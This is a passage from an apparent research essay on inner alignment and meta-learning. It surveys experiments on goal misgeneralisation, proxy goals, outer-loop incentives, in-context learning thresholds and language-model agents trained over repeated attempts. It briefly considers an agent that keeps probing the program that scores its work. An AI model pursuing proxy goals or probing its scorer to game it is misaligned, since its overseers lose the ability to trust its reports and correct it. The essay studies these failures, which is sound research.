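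*Open-Ended Learning Leads to Generally Capable Agents* (2021) provides a closer parallel to Hubinger's test by changing a different input, the description of the agent's goal. The agents received this description at every step, and in training it never changed within an episode. On 500 test tasks, the experimenters lengthened the episode, gave the agent one goal for the first third, and then switched to another. The agent scored almost exactly as well on the second goal as an agent whose memory they had cleared at the switch. The agents' behaviour therefore depended on the goal description they were currently receiving, and memories of the old goal did not interfere. But the description specified the goal directly, whereas an RL² agent has to work out what to do from rewards.

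### Rewards that never occurred in training

If every training task has the same reward function, an agent can do well without using the reward to find out what to do. Grigsby, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-Reinforcement Learning with Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning*, tested what happens when the reward function then changes. They trained agents to control a simulated two-legged walker in 10,000 variations that differed in body shape, joint range, motor damping and ground friction. During training, they always rewarded walking forwards. In new variations, they rewarded walking backwards, crouching, or walking in a crouch. The standard meta-reinforcement-learning agent failed to follow the new rewards.

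The theory of the ideal meta-learner predicts that training would not prepare an agent for a task that never occurred in training. Such a task starts with a probability of zero, so no amount of reward for crouching can make it probable. When the agent sees rewards that no training task could have produced, its behaviour depends on how the network happens to generalise.

The walker experiment resembles Hubinger's test. Grigsby and colleagues changed the real task as well as the displayed reward, but changing the task makes no difference to a frozen agent. Unlike Hubinger's test, the experiment did not measure how well the agent still did by the old reward, which would distinguish an agent that keeps walking forwards from one that flounders. Also, an agent that has never had to crouch may be unable to, whatever its objective.

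Another of their experiments partly removes the second problem. Their own system, MetaBFM, can run the same network in two modes. One follows rewards in the way that ordinary meta-reinforcement learning trains an agent to. The other estimates the objective explicitly, by choosing a list of weights $z$ that best explains the rewards seen so far:

$$z^* = \arg\min_z \sum_i \left(r_i - \phi(s_i)^\top z\right)^2.$$

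Here $\phi(s_i)$ is a list of learned features of state $s_i$. If one feature were the height of the walker's body and low positions earned the most reward, that feature would get a negative weight. The network has trained to act well for many values of $z$, including some that correspond to no reward function in its training tasks.

On 50 simulated robot-arm tasks, Grigsby and colleagues added a reward for reaching a hidden target, chosen from places the arm had visited while exploring. With the explicit estimate, MetaBFM kept improving well beyond the two episodes it had trained for. In reward-following mode, its success stayed near chance. The weights were the same in both modes, so the network could make the required movements, and the failure lay in getting from the reward to the right behaviour. (Neither mode succeeded on five entirely new manipulation tasks.)

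An RL² agent can learn to follow unfamiliar rewards if its training includes enough different ones. Grigsby and colleagues tested standard agents in a grid of coloured squares, each with its own payout. The agents generalised to new payouts and layouts only after training on a wide variety of both. The training tasks therefore determine how much an inner learner's behaviour depends on the reward it observes.

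### Proxies for the reward

The third kind of test separates the reward from something that accompanied it in training. Hubinger's list also included this kind of test, and Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) credit him with the idea for one of the mazes in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They define goal misgeneralisation as when an agent keeps its skills in a new environment but appears to pursue the wrong goal. They distinguish this from a loss of capability, where the agent gets stuck or acts at random.

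Their agents were feedforward networks without memory, trained on video games with randomly generated levels. In CoinRun, an agent has to get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin, which was always at the right-hand end of the level during training. When the coin was somewhere else, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end. Placing the coin at random in 2% of training levels greatly reduced the problem. Another agent, trained to reach a yellow line in a maze, chose a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time.

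A third agent was trained in mazes with twice as many chests as keys, where it earned rewards by using keys to open chests. In mazes with twice as many keys as chests, it went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest, although it could use only half of them. Here the proxy, collecting keys, was a means to the reward and had been a good strategy while keys were scarce.

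Agents with memory can make the same mistakes. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) repeated the CoinRun experiment with a recurrent network, which again ran past the coin. The problem disappeared when the coin could be anywhere in the last fifth of the training levels.

Their most relevant case for meta-learning is an agent that has to visit coloured spheres in an order that changes with every episode. It receives a reward for visiting the right sphere next and a penalty for visiting a wrong one, and it observes both as inputs. In training, a partner often visited the spheres in the correct order and then sometimes disappeared. The agent learned to follow the partner and to remember the order once the partner had gone, so it was adapting to a new task within each episode.

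Shah and colleagues then replaced the partner with an "anti-expert" that visited the spheres in a very bad order. The agent kept following it, collected one penalty after another, and scored far lower than a random policy. It still navigated skilfully around obstacles. When the researchers instead turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck, which is a loss of capability.

This is good evidence that the agent's choices depended more on its partner than on the reward it observed, but weaker evidence that following the partner was its goal. The partner was never wrong in training, so an agent trying to maximise reward might behave the same way if it was wrongly certain that partners know the right order. An extra training signal had also rewarded the network for predicting the partner's position, which may have made the partner especially prominent in its activations. The agent's developers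 suggested training with a wider range of partners, so that following would earn reward only when the partner was reliable.

A proxy can diverge from the reward simply because episodes are longer than in training. In another of Shah and colleagues' games, the agent collects apples for reward and can pick up shields against monsters. An agent trained on 25-step episodes, when monsters were almost always present, kept collecting shields in 200-step episodes after most of the monsters were gone. Agents trained on 100-step episodes did not do this.

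A language model can pick up the wrong task from its prompt alone. Shah and colleagues gave Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters, ten example dialogues about evaluating sums such as $x + y - 3$. The prompt told the model to give the answer once it knew all the values, and in every example it had to ask the user for two unknown values first. Gopher handled sums with one or three unknowns correctly, but when asked for 6 + 2 it replied "What's 6?". The examples fitted both "ask for whatever is missing" and "ask at least one question before answering", and Gopher's behaviour fitted the second.

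Proxy goals can survive training partly because the usual objective is an average over tasks. If the coin is away from the end in 1% of levels, an agent that always runs to the end loses at most 1% of the possible reward. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) proves that approximately maximising average reward can therefore leave a wrong goal in place. The minimax approach instead minimises worst-case regret, where regret is the gap between the best possible reward on a level and what the agent earns. In the paper's formal setting, approximately minimising worst-case regret rules out goal misgeneralisation, because the agent scores poorly if the proxy fails badly on even one kind of level. In grid-world experiments, training on random levels produced goal misgeneralisation. Existing regret-based methods were more robust but did not always find the ideal policy.

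### Objectives from an outer loop

Changing the training procedure can also change what an agent appears to pursue, even with the same reward function. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) studied learners that can make their own future tasks easier. A news recommender, for example, could predict clicks more accurately if its unpredictable readers left.

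In one of their tests, an agent plays a version of the prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Its reward is

$$R_t = I(a_{t-1} = C) - \tfrac{1}{2} I(a_t = C) - \tfrac{1}{2},$$

where $C$ means cooperating and $I$ is 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise. Cooperating costs 0.5 now and brings 1 at the next step. An agent that always cooperates earns 0 per step, and one that always defects earns −0.5. But the researchers trained the agents on their immediate reward only, which favours defecting, and under ordinary training the agents almost always learned to defect.

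The researchers then added an outer loop called population-based training, which trains many agents in parallel, regularly replaces the worst fifth with copies of the best fifth, and randomly adjusts learning settings such as the learning rate. In large populations, agents then often cooperated. A different outer loop, which maximised the reward summed over several steps, had the same effect. Population-based training led to cooperation even when it compared agents after every step. Krueger and colleagues think this is because an agent that is cooperating now has probably just cooperated, and so is receiving the benefit when it is compared with the others.

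Each agent's policy was a single number, its probability of defecting. Such a policy cannot contain a search or represent an objective, so the far-sighted behaviour came entirely from how the outer loop selected agents. Hubinger had proposed a similar experiment, in which an agent could increase its reward in the next episode. A commenter replied that doing so might not count as a failure of inner alignment, since the training scheme as a whole had been selecting for it. The same reasoning applies here, because the base objective is whatever the complete training procedure selects for, and adding an outer loop changed it.

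Krueger and colleagues could nearly eliminate the effect by moving agents between copies of the environment, so that the benefit of cooperating went to a different agent. This did not work well in their simulation of a news recommender, which they built so that recommendations changed readers' interests and loyalty. With population-based training, the recommender's accuracy rose faster, but it also changed its readers faster. Above 60% accuracy, it changed them more than a recommender with ordinary training did at the same accuracy.

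These learners adapted by changing their weights, so none of them was an RL² agent. But an engineer could also use population-based training to tune an RL² agent, and might then select for effects beyond the trial over which the agent's reward is supposed to count.

### Wrong goals without a mesa-objective

Goal misgeneralisation, in which an agent competently does something its designers did not intend, does not prove that a network has a mesa-objective. Langosco and colleagues say that their work does not demonstrate mesa-optimisation. Shah and colleagues define an agent's goal as one its behaviour is consistent with, without requiring that the network represent it. A tendency to run right and jump over obstacles is enough to explain the CoinRun agent's behaviour, and a tendency to stay close to the partner explains most of the other agent's behaviour with the anti-expert.

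Langosco and colleagues also found direct evidence against the agent having a single, consistent goal in CoinRun. Their network had two outputs, one that chose actions (the actor) and one that estimated future reward (the critic). The critic gave high values to positions next to the wall at the end of the level, whether or not a coin was visible. If the actor had been trying to reach the positions with the highest values, it should have stopped at the wall. When the researchers made the wall permeable, the agent ran through it all 114 times it got there. A researcher who had found the critic's values inside the network and taken them for its objective would have predicted the wrong behaviour.

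A formal measure of goal-directedness does not solve this problem. Langosco and colleagues count behaviour as goal-directed if a mixture of reward-seeking agents explains it better than a mixture of arbitrary policies. In a small grid, an agent that walked to where its goal used to be had a 0.9999 probability of being goal-directed by this measure, compared with 0.07 for a policy that had memorised one path and behaved randomly off it. But the calculation uses only the agent's path, so a fixed rule that led to the same square from anywhere would also count as goal-directed.

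The internal difference still affects what happens as systems improve. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans using a model of the world and a biased internal estimate of reward. A better model of the world would make it pursue the wrong goal more competently. An agent that follows a fixed rule has no such model to improve. Experimenters could look for this difference by blocking the usual way to the proxy. If a CoinRun agent had to go left first to reach the end of the level, one that only runs right would get stuck, while a planner with the end as its goal could take the detour. In one experiment, Langosco and colleagues trained an agent to reach cheese in the upper right corner of a maze. It found its way to that corner in new mazes even when the cheese wasn't there, which takes more than always moving in one direction. They did not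 examine whether the network compared routes.

The same uncertainty would apply to an agent that kept probing the program that scores its work. An observer could describe its behavioural objective as finding out how the scorer works, whether the agent was searching for ways to learn about the scorer or training had reinforced a habit of probing whatever determines a score.

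## What happens to inner learning as tasks, models and memory grow?

Most of the networks described so far were small, and each had trained on a narrow family of tasks. In 2020 Demski described a spectrum from a good conditional model, which recognises which of many familiar situations it is in, to a general-purpose learning algorithm. He expected existing methods to keep moving towards the second as engineers scaled them up, and so to produce more powerful mesa-optimisers.

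A system's position on the spectrum matters for safety because it affects how the system behaves in new situations. Training tightly constrains a system that only identifies which known task it faces. It places much looser constraints on a system that learns on the fly, so that system has more room to competently do something its designers did not intend.

Shah found this reasonable and wasn't sure how else to think about it, but he doubted that the spectrum contained a jump. He compared the difference between a conditional model and a general learner to the difference between warm and hot water, not between water and ice. He pointed out that even human reasoning could be described formally as a very good conditional model.

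As systems move along the spectrum, a network might adapt to a wider range of tasks, adapt faster, or make more use of internal search. These changes need not happen together. For example, a bandit player trained on more kinds of levers might cope with a wider range of bandits and still only update running totals. Experimenters can measure range and speed from behaviour, but they usually have to look inside the network to detect search. Hoppmann and Scholz warn that without precise definitions and measures, it is hard to tell whether the abilities that emerge in large models are genuine meta-learning.

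### From memorising to learning

Kirsch, Harrison and colleagues (2022), in *General-Purpose In-Context Learning by Meta-Learning Transformers*, varied the number of training tasks over several orders of magnitude. Few real collections of tasks are that large, so they generated tasks from MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digit images. For each task, they multiplied every image by a new random matrix and shuffled which label went with which digit, so a scrambled 3 might be labelled 7 in one task and 0 in another. The largest training sets had 2²⁵ tasks, or about 34 million.

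A transformer received 100 images from one task in sequence and had to label each one. The correct label arrived with the next image. After training the model to minimise the errors on all 100 predictions, the researchers froze its weights and compared the accuracy of its first and last predictions.

They also trained an ordinary classifier that saw one image at a time, without any examples. The number of tasks it could fit grew in proportion to its size, as expected of a network that stores a solution for each task. It never generalised to new tasks.

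The transformer went through three stages as the number of tasks increased. With few tasks, it memorised them all, so it did well from the first image and did not improve over the sequence. With more tasks, it did improve, but only on tasks from its training set, which it had learned to identify. With at least 2¹³ (8,192) tasks and a large enough network, it also improved on new tasks. The middle stage corresponds to what Demski called task location, and the last is closer to what he meant by a mesa-learner.

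The table shows how accurately different systems labelled the hundredth image after 99 examples. The transformer and the LSTM, a recurrent network, had trained only on tasks made from MNIST digits. Guessing would be right about 10% of the time.

| Test images | Transformer | LSTM | Gradient descent |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST (digits) | 73.7% | 25.4% | 70.3% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 62.2% | 28.1% | 50.8% |
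| KMNIST (Japanese characters) | 53.4% | 18.1% | 37.9% |
| CIFAR10 (photographs) | 19.4% | 12.1% | 14.8% |
| SVHN (house numbers) | 14.6% | 11.1% | 10.2% |

The transformer had clearly learned something that works beyond digits. The comparison with gradient descent is less impressive than it looks, because that method updated a simple classifier only once per example. The transformer also did poorly on photographs. Accuracy on CIFAR10 rose to about 45% when Kirsch and colleagues first passed all the images through a network trained on a large collection of photographs, even though the transformer itself was still meta-trained only on digits. Prior knowledge of photographs thus helped the same kind of learner learn from them much faster.

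The paper does not identify the algorithm the transformer learned. The transformer may simply give each new image the label of the most similar earlier one. This rule would become more accurate with more examples, and it would work on new tasks because multiplying images by a random matrix roughly preserves which ones are similar. But it would not fit a model to the examples, let alone compare plans.

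The transition to general learning was abrupt in some of these experiments. The researchers trained a smaller transformer 32 times for each number of tasks, changing only the random seed. At around 6,000 tasks, some runs ended up memorising and others generalising, with almost none in between. With more tasks, every run generalised. This looks more like water turning to ice than Shah's comparison suggests. But the transition was much smoother when the tasks came from images of clothing. Even the general learner could only sort inputs of one format into ten classes, and Demski's spectrum is much wider, so progress along it could be gradual even if it consists of many abrupt transitions like this one.

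More tasks also made training harder. With 2¹⁶ tasks, the loss hardly changed for about 35,000 steps and then dropped sharply. Adding tasks lengthened this plateau, so some runs were still on it when training ended after 50,000 steps. Larger batches shortened it. The plateau disappeared when the researchers used the same shuffling of labels for part of each batch, which gave the network something easy to memorise before it learned to generalise. They suspect that many natural sources of data, including language, also contain parts that are easy to memorise. If so, the mixture of tasks may affect training as much as their number does.

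### Memory and parameters

A network with frozen weights has to keep whatever it learns about a new task in its memory. Genewein and colleagues proved that a predictor without memory cannot in general match the Bayesian ideal, however many parameters it has. The same is true of a predictor that sees only a fixed number of recent observations, although the team expects longer windows to give much better approximations.

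Kirsch and colleagues tested the effect of memory by training several architectures with different state sizes. A network's state is all the information from earlier examples that it can use for its next prediction. State size was a better predictor than parameter count of how well an architecture learned new tasks. Architectures with similar state sizes performed about equally well, even when their parameter counts were very different.

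The transformer's advantage over the LSTM in the table is therefore unsurprising. With the default settings, the transformer has four layers of eight attention heads, and each head stores a 32-number key and a 32-number value for every example. That is 2,048 numbers per example, or about 205,000 after 100 examples. The LSTM had to summarise all the examples in a hidden state of 256 numbers. A larger hidden state might have helped, but LSTMs with larger states were harder to train.

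### The Adaptive Agent

*Human-Timescale Adaptation in an Open-Ended Task Space* (DeepMind's Adaptive Agents Team, 2023) reports similar comparisons for reinforcement learning. Its agent, AdA, is a much larger version of RL². AdA acts in XLand 2.0, a simulated three-dimensional world, with a first-person view. The world can generate more than 10⁴⁰ tasks. Each has a goal, such as bringing about a certain arrangement of objects, and rules for what happens when objects meet. For example, a purple cube might replace a yellow sphere and a black cube when they come close. The agent receives a description of the goal, but some or all of the rules may be hidden, so it has to experiment.

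Each attempt at a task lasts 10 to 40 seconds, and as in RL², the agent's memory carries over to the next attempt. During training, the agent had one to six attempts per task. The team tested it on 1,000 new tasks from the training distribution and 30 designed by hand. They scored its last attempt relative to the score of an agent given further training on the test tasks.

On more than 80% of the new tasks in the main test, AdA did better when it had more attempts. On the hand-designed tasks, it improved about as fast as human players, though the humans' controls lagged. In a task where certain combinations of objects led to a dead end, AdA tried different combinations until it found the solution, then repeated it more efficiently. It failed at a task that required using one object as a tool to move another, though some people could do it. Such situations are extremely rare in XLand, so even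 AdA's range seems to depend on what its training tasks contain.

The team then changed one part of the set-up at a time.

| What changed | Values compared | Effect on scores in new tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Size of the transformer | 6 million to 265 million parameters | Higher, especially with more attempts |
| Effective memory | 600 to 4,200 time steps | Higher, especially with more attempts |
| Pool of training tasks | 200 million or 25 billion | Higher, especially for the larger model |
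| Maximum attempts in training | 6 or 24 | Higher in later attempts |

Larger models and longer memories improved the agent's first attempt and also increased how much it gained from experience. They helped most on the tasks where the agent scored lowest, which suggests that they widened the range of tasks it could handle. But the DeepMind team used only one random seed for each of these comparisons, on the grounds that results varied little between seeds. When the team accounted for the amount of computation used, the largest model was not always the best choice.

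The effect of model size also depended on the training method. All the models in the size comparison began by imitating the same agent, which had 23 million transformer parameters. In a separate test without this imitation, a model with 265 million transformer parameters did much worse than one with 23 million. Agents also did far better when they trained on tasks near the limit of their abilities than when they trained on tasks picked at random.

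Scores on five attempts kept improving as the effective memory grew from 1,800 to 4,200 time steps, even though five attempts take at most 1,500. This is probably because an effective memory of 1,800 steps stores only the last 300 directly, and older information survives only if the network has passed it on from layer to layer. A longer memory gives the agent direct access to more of its experience, which fits Kirsch and colleagues' findings about state size.

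However, extending the agents' memory was not enough to keep them learning for longer, because they had no reason to use the extra memory during training. Agents trained with up to six attempts stopped improving after 13 attempts. To keep improving for over half an hour, agents needed both a longer memory and training with up to 24 attempts.

When AdA experiments with objects, it searches the outside world, as Duan and colleagues' maze agent does when it explores. An agent could do this by trying untested combinations and remembering the results, without predicting any of them. If researchers found look-ahead inside AdA, its origin would be less clear than in the Sokoban networks, because AdA's training algorithm explicitly trained a component to predict rewards, values and actions up to four steps ahead.

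### Thresholds in task diversity

In regression, we can calculate exactly what a network should predict if it has memorised its training tasks. Suppose each output is the input times a hidden weight, plus a little noise, and the training tasks use only the weights 1 and 3. A new task with a weight of 5 gives the examples (1, 5) and (2, 10). A Bayesian predictor that considers only the training tasks infers a weight of 3, because 3 fits the examples better than 1. It therefore predicts 9 for an input of 3, and further examples only strengthen that inference. Ridge regression, which allows any weight, predicts a value close to the correct answer of 15.

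Allan Raventós and colleagues used this difference in *Pretraining task diversity and the emergence of non-Bayesian in-context learning for regression* (2023). They varied the number of training tasks, each defined by a different weight vector, but kept the total number of training sequences the same, so more tasks meant fewer sequences for each. With up to about 2⁶ (64) tasks, transformers closely matched the Bayesian predictor for the training tasks and could not solve new ones. Above a threshold of about 2¹¹·⁵ (roughly 2,900) tasks, small transformers could solve new tasks, and their learning curves resembled those of a transformer trained on an unlimited supply of tasks. Training for two million steps instead of 500,000 produced similar learning curves.

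Above the threshold, the networks no longer matched the best predictor for their training distribution. That predictor considers only the training tasks and has the lowest possible training loss, so a network that solves new tasks as well as ridge regression must have a training loss above the minimum. Raventós and colleagues concluded that the networks' ability to learn new tasks depended on their departure from this optimum.

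This weakens one reason to expect scale to produce general learners. If the number of training tasks is finite, better training or more capacity to store solutions might bring a network closer to the ideal for those tasks, and so make it worse at new ones.

### General learning that fades

In 2023, Aaditya Singh and colleagues reported that in-context learning can appear during training and then fade if training continues. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers* (2026), Gibson, Cui and Reddy linked this fading to the threshold in task diversity.

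One study trained two-layer transformers on sequences from Markov chains, random processes in which the probabilities for the next state depend only on the current one. Each chain had ten states and its own table of probabilities. A network can predict such a sequence in two ways. It can count which states have followed the current one so far, which works for any chain. Or it can identify which training chain it is seeing and use that chain's probabilities, stored in its weights.

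Looking up the chain works only for training chains, but it needs less data than counting transitions. Suppose state A nearly always leads to B in one training chain and to C in another. After seeing A followed by B, a network that looks up the chain can identify it with fair confidence and predict what follows the other nine states. A network that counts transitions has to see each of those states before it can predict what comes next. The lookup network therefore adapts faster on training chains, and an experimenter who measured only that speed might rank it above the more general counting network.

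Gibson and colleagues found that what the network learned depended on the number of training chains. Below a first threshold, it learned to look up chains and never became good at new ones. Above that threshold, it abruptly learned to count pairs of neighbouring states and could handle new chains. The researchers attribute the threshold to which method the network learns first. Learning to count takes the same time regardless of the number of chains, but when there are few, the network memorises them before it learns to count.

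If the number of chains was only moderately above the first threshold, the network's skill with new chains did not last. The network kept lowering its training loss by memorising the chains, and it gradually switched from counting to looking them up. The duration $\Delta\tau$ of the phase in which it could generalise followed

$$\Delta\tau \propto (K_2 - K)^{-\gamma}, \qquad \gamma \approx 2,$$

where $K$ is the number of training chains and $K_2$ is a second threshold. Halving the distance to $K_2$ makes the phase about four times as long. Gibson and colleagues propose that with more than $K_2$ chains, the network goes on generalising indefinitely because it cannot reliably store and retrieve so many. No training run can confirm "indefinitely", but they also found that networks above this threshold did not reliably encode any of the individual chains.

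If storage capacity sets the second threshold, a larger network should have a higher one. Enlarging a network without adding tasks could then turn a lasting general learner into a temporary one. Kirsch and colleagues found that their transformers needed a certain size to generalise at all, but both could be true. A network needs enough capacity to run a general learning algorithm, and with much more capacity and long enough training, it may memorise the tasks instead. The DeepMind result on task pools fits this explanation, since the larger model benefited more from the larger pool, which the team took as a sign that large models are especially prone to overfitting small pools.

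### Does scale favour search?

The experiments with generated images and with AdA measured both range and speed, and the regression experiments measured range, but none tested for internal search. Only Gibson and colleagues traced the mechanisms, by replacing the signal on one connection at a time with its average and measuring how the predictions changed. The counting network used an induction head, a kind of retrieval circuit also found in language models. The memorising network condensed the sequence into a representation of the chain, which adjusted the output of later layers. Neither mechanism generates options and compares them by their consequences. But counting is the best general method for Markov chains, so training would not be expected to favour search here.

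Harder tasks could provide such a reason. As a maze gets larger, the number of possible layouts grows much faster than the work of solving it. The five-by-five grid discussed earlier has about 1.1 trillion layouts, while a ten-by-ten grid has 180 places for an internal wall, which gives about 1.5 × 10⁵⁴ layouts. The short maze-solving program has to visit at most 25 squares in the smaller maze and 100 in the larger. No realistic increase in a network's size would let it store the answers for the larger mazes, but a search would need only about four times as much work.

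Demski had considered the opposite possibility, that the most efficient network would never search because it could store a compressed version of the search's results. A commenter replied that a circuit that simulates a search is not much larger than the number of steps in the search, while storing the results can take far more space. This reply is convincing for mazes, but for other problems the search may take an impractical number of steps, and a network would have to approximate the answer whether it searched or stored results.

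Larger networks can also store more and better shortcuts, including rules of thumb that fail only on rare mazes and so reduce average reward only slightly. As networks grow, they can add rules for the rarer mazes, which leaves less reward to gain from learning to search. But extra layers also allow more steps of search before each action, so growth in size alone doesn't clearly favour either shortcuts or search.

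The effect of task variety depends on what the tasks have in common. More tasks make it harder to store a separate solution for each, which favours whatever procedure works for all of them. For the scrambled images, that procedure could be comparison with earlier examples, and for Markov chains it was counting. More variety favours planning only when the tasks all require foreseeing consequences. In another online discussion, one commenter thought that machine learning itself would be hard to do without search. Another answered that people and meta-learned systems both learn reasonably well without it, depending on how loosely one uses the word "search".

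XLand is a better candidate than images or Markov chains because some of its tasks have dead ends that an agent could avoid by predicting what a combination of objects will do. Researchers could train agents of several sizes on small and large pools of such tasks, then give each agent the waiting test suggested earlier for RL² agents. This would show whether extra time helps more as the pool or the model grows. The test is needed because higher scores alone could come from either better planning or better shortcuts.

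## Are today's language-model agents meta-learners at large scale?

AI companies now train language models by reinforcement learning on large collections of tasks, such as fixing software or answering questions with a web browser. The model reads a task, writes reasoning and a command, reads the result, and repeats this until it gives an answer. A program scores the outcome, and the training algorithm adjusts the weights to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. After release the weights stay fixed, but the model can still change its approach when something fails. This looks much like RL² with a larger network and a wider range of tasks.

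### How well the conditions match

We can check language-model agents against Sharkey's four conditions for learned optimisation. The model's context, the text it can read at any moment, serves as its memory. This text includes the model's own commands, so it contains information about past actions. The training tasks also vary far more than bandits with different payouts.

The remaining condition, that observations carry information about reward, holds only in part. An RL² agent receives its last reward as an input, whereas a language model's reward usually goes only to the training algorithm. The model can sometimes work out how well it is doing, for instance when it runs a program and reads that a test failed, but it gets no such feedback when it answers a mathematics question in one go.

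A long task can also exceed an agent's memory. In *Openhagen Worlds* (2026), models must choose experiments that will reveal a hidden answer, and in the longest tasks older results drop out of the context. On one family of problems, a model called Flash succeeded 96% of the time at medium length and 6% at the greatest length, although the individual stages were no harder.

The number of attempts is a more important difference. *Meta-RL Induces Exploration in Language Agents* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) points out that standard training generates a group of attempts at the same task independently, so the model can't use one attempt to prepare for another. Suppose an agent solves a puzzle 30% of the time by guessing. It could instead use its first attempt to examine the puzzle, failing that attempt but solving the puzzle on every later one. Training on single attempts favours guessing,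 which earns 0.3 on average, while examining the puzzle earns 0. If training instead rewards the total number of successes in three attempts, it favours examining the puzzle first, which earns 2, over guessing, which earns 0.9 on average.

A model trained on single attempts can still learn to experiment within an attempt, and long software tasks give it plenty of opportunity. But its training doesn't reward it for failing one attempt in order to do better on the next.

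### Training across attempts

Two groups have restored the missing structure. *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* (Lin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) presents ORBIT, a method that gives a model three attempts at each task, keeps the full record in its context, and rewards it for the number of successes. Lin and Zhu's group trained Qwen3-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on Minesweeper, Hangman, Wordle, Blackjack and a version of rock-paper-scissors against an opponent with fixed habits. They tested it on 256 mazes and 256 games of Mastermind, neither of which was in this training. In the mazes, the model could see only the four neighbouring squares. In Mastermind, it had three guesses per attempt at a hidden three-digit code.

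For comparison, they trained the same model on the same five games with a reward for single attempts. The table shows how often each version succeeded on its third attempt.

| Model | Maze | Mastermind |
|---|---|---|
| Before this training | 22% | 27% |
| Trained on single attempts | 45% | 21% |
| ORBIT | 55% | 59% |

ORBIT's success rate rose with each attempt in both games, while the single-attempt version soon stopped improving or got worse. Larger models gained most on the third attempt, and the largest, with 14 billion parameters, did about as well as OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025.

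The games were new, but Mastermind resembles Wordle. In both, the player must find a hidden sequence from clues about which symbols are right and which are in the right place. ORBIT also explored only slightly more after a failure than the single-attempt version. It visited an average of 4.69 new states in the second attempt, compared with 4.11 for the single-attempt version and 1.64 for the original model, so most of the increase over the original model came from ordinary reinforcement learning.

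ORBIT updated the model's weights only 100 times, so it probably did not build a learning algorithm from nothing, as the training of Wang and colleagues' bandit player did. More likely, it trained the model to apply abilities it already had to a record of its own failures, which is partly what Demski called task location.

Jiang and colleagues' method, LaMer, stops after the first success and gives less weight to later attempts. Its objective is

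$$J = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{n=0}^{N-1} \gamma^n R_n\right],$$

where $R_n$ is the reward from attempt $n$, counting from zero, and $\gamma$ sets how much later attempts matter. In the puzzle above, with $\gamma = 0.6$, examining is worth 0.6 and guessing about 0.48. With $\gamma = 0.3$, examining is worth 0.3 and guessing about 0.38, so training would favour guessing again.

They trained a 4-billion-parameter model separately on each of several tasks, using the same amount of training data as the best single-attempt method. The table gives the percentage of test problems solved within one attempt and within three.

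| Task | Single-attempt training: one, three | LaMer: one, three |
|---|---|---|
| Sokoban | 41.6, 44.1 | 42.4, 55.9 |
| Minesweeper | 52.0, 55.1 | 44.1, 74.4 |
| Simulated online shopping | 73.4, 75.2 | 67.8, 89.1 |

In Minesweeper and shopping, LaMer did worse on the first attempt but much better overall, as one would expect of an agent that uses the first attempt partly to learn. On simulated household chores, it also did better on two kinds of chore left out of training (81.0% against 58.1%, and 50.2% against 36.0%).

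After each failure, LaMer prompts the model to write a note on what went wrong, and training rewards the note according to how the next attempt goes. In Sokoban, the model scored 56.4% when it could read only its notes and 34.8% when it could read only the full record of its moves. Much of what it carried from one attempt to the next was therefore in plain sentences. *MAGE* (2026) extends this kind of training to games against a varied population of other agents.

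### Learning from a number in the prompt

Some models can use rewards without any training of this kind, such as the creative-writing model in *Reward Is Enough*, which had its earlier attempts and their scores in its prompt. The paper used the same set-up for the Game of 24, in which a player combines four given numbers by arithmetic to make 24. GPT-4.1 had 50 attempts at each of 100 problems. Its instructions alternated between trying something different from every earlier attempt and giving its best answer in light of the highest-scoring ones.

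With this method, GPT-4.1 solved 90% of the problems at least once. It solved 49% with 50 independent attempts, 47% with Self-Refine, in which it criticised its own answers in words, and 44% when it wrote reflections on them. A single attempt succeeded 6% of the time. GPT-4.1 itself scored the attempts by rating how likely each step was to lead to 24, so the scores added no outside information about the right answer. In a simulated science laboratory, where the environment supplied the rewards, the method eventually did about 20% better than the alternatives.

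The advantage did not hold on one set of competition mathematics problems, where Qwen3-32B solved 80% with scores in its prompt and 83% with Self-Refine, a difference of one problem in thirty.

The model did significantly worse when told only to vary its answers, without seeing scores, and when shown only its last three attempts. The improvement therefore depended on the scores and a long record of them. In another test, the model had to reproduce the abstracts of papers published after its training data ended. Independent attempts soon stopped improving, but attempts guided by scores were still getting closer to the real text after 200 rounds. The model could not have remembered the abstracts, so it must have used information from the scores.

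The researchers call this reinforcement learning because it behaves like reinforcement learning, and the evidence supports that as a description of the behaviour. But the instructions told the model when to explore and when to build on its best attempts, so people supplied part of the procedure. The researchers also found that 597 of the 2,048 attention heads in Qwen3-32B attended significantly more or less to high-scoring responses. Better responses probably also differ from worse ones in their wording, so some of these heads may respond to the text rather than the score.

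### Exploration in simple bandits

GPT-4 had difficulty with bandit problems, which a general meta-learner should handle easily, since networks with 48 memory units could learn to play them in 2016. *Exploration with Foundation Models* (2025) reports that models often settled early on a worse lever unless the prompt told them to explore.

Training helps, but may leave the weakness in place. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Greedy Wins*, trained two small Qwen models on bandits with five levers. They compared them with UCB, short for "upper confidence bound", a standard method that pulls the lever with the highest value of

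$$\bar{r}_a + C\sqrt{\frac{\ln t}{N_a}}.$$

Here $\bar{r}_a$ is the lever's average reward so far, $N_a$ is how often the player has pulled it, $t$ is the total number of pulls, and $C$ is a constant that Chen and colleagues set to 0.5. After 20 pulls, a lever with an average of 0.6 from one pull scores 1.47 and a lever with an average of 1.0 from seven pulls scores 1.33, so UCB tries the first lever again.

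On average, the trained models did about as well as UCB, even in games six times longer than those in training. But they were more likely than untrained models to stop exploring too soon and fail badly. Models that had trained by imitating UCB often beat it on average because they had learned greedier versions of it. Training on average reward does little to prevent these rare failures.

Language models also carry over associations from ordinary text. In *Semantic Bandits*, Austin, Suleman and Cheung (2026) gave three models a choice of three levers, named either with random strings or with the words "Highest", "Intermediate" and "Lowest". In the misleading condition, the worst lever was named "Highest". The table shows regret, which is 0 for always pulling the best lever, 1 for always pulling the worst, and 0.5 on average for picking at random.

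| Player | Random strings | Accurate ranks | Misleading ranks |
|---|---|---|---|
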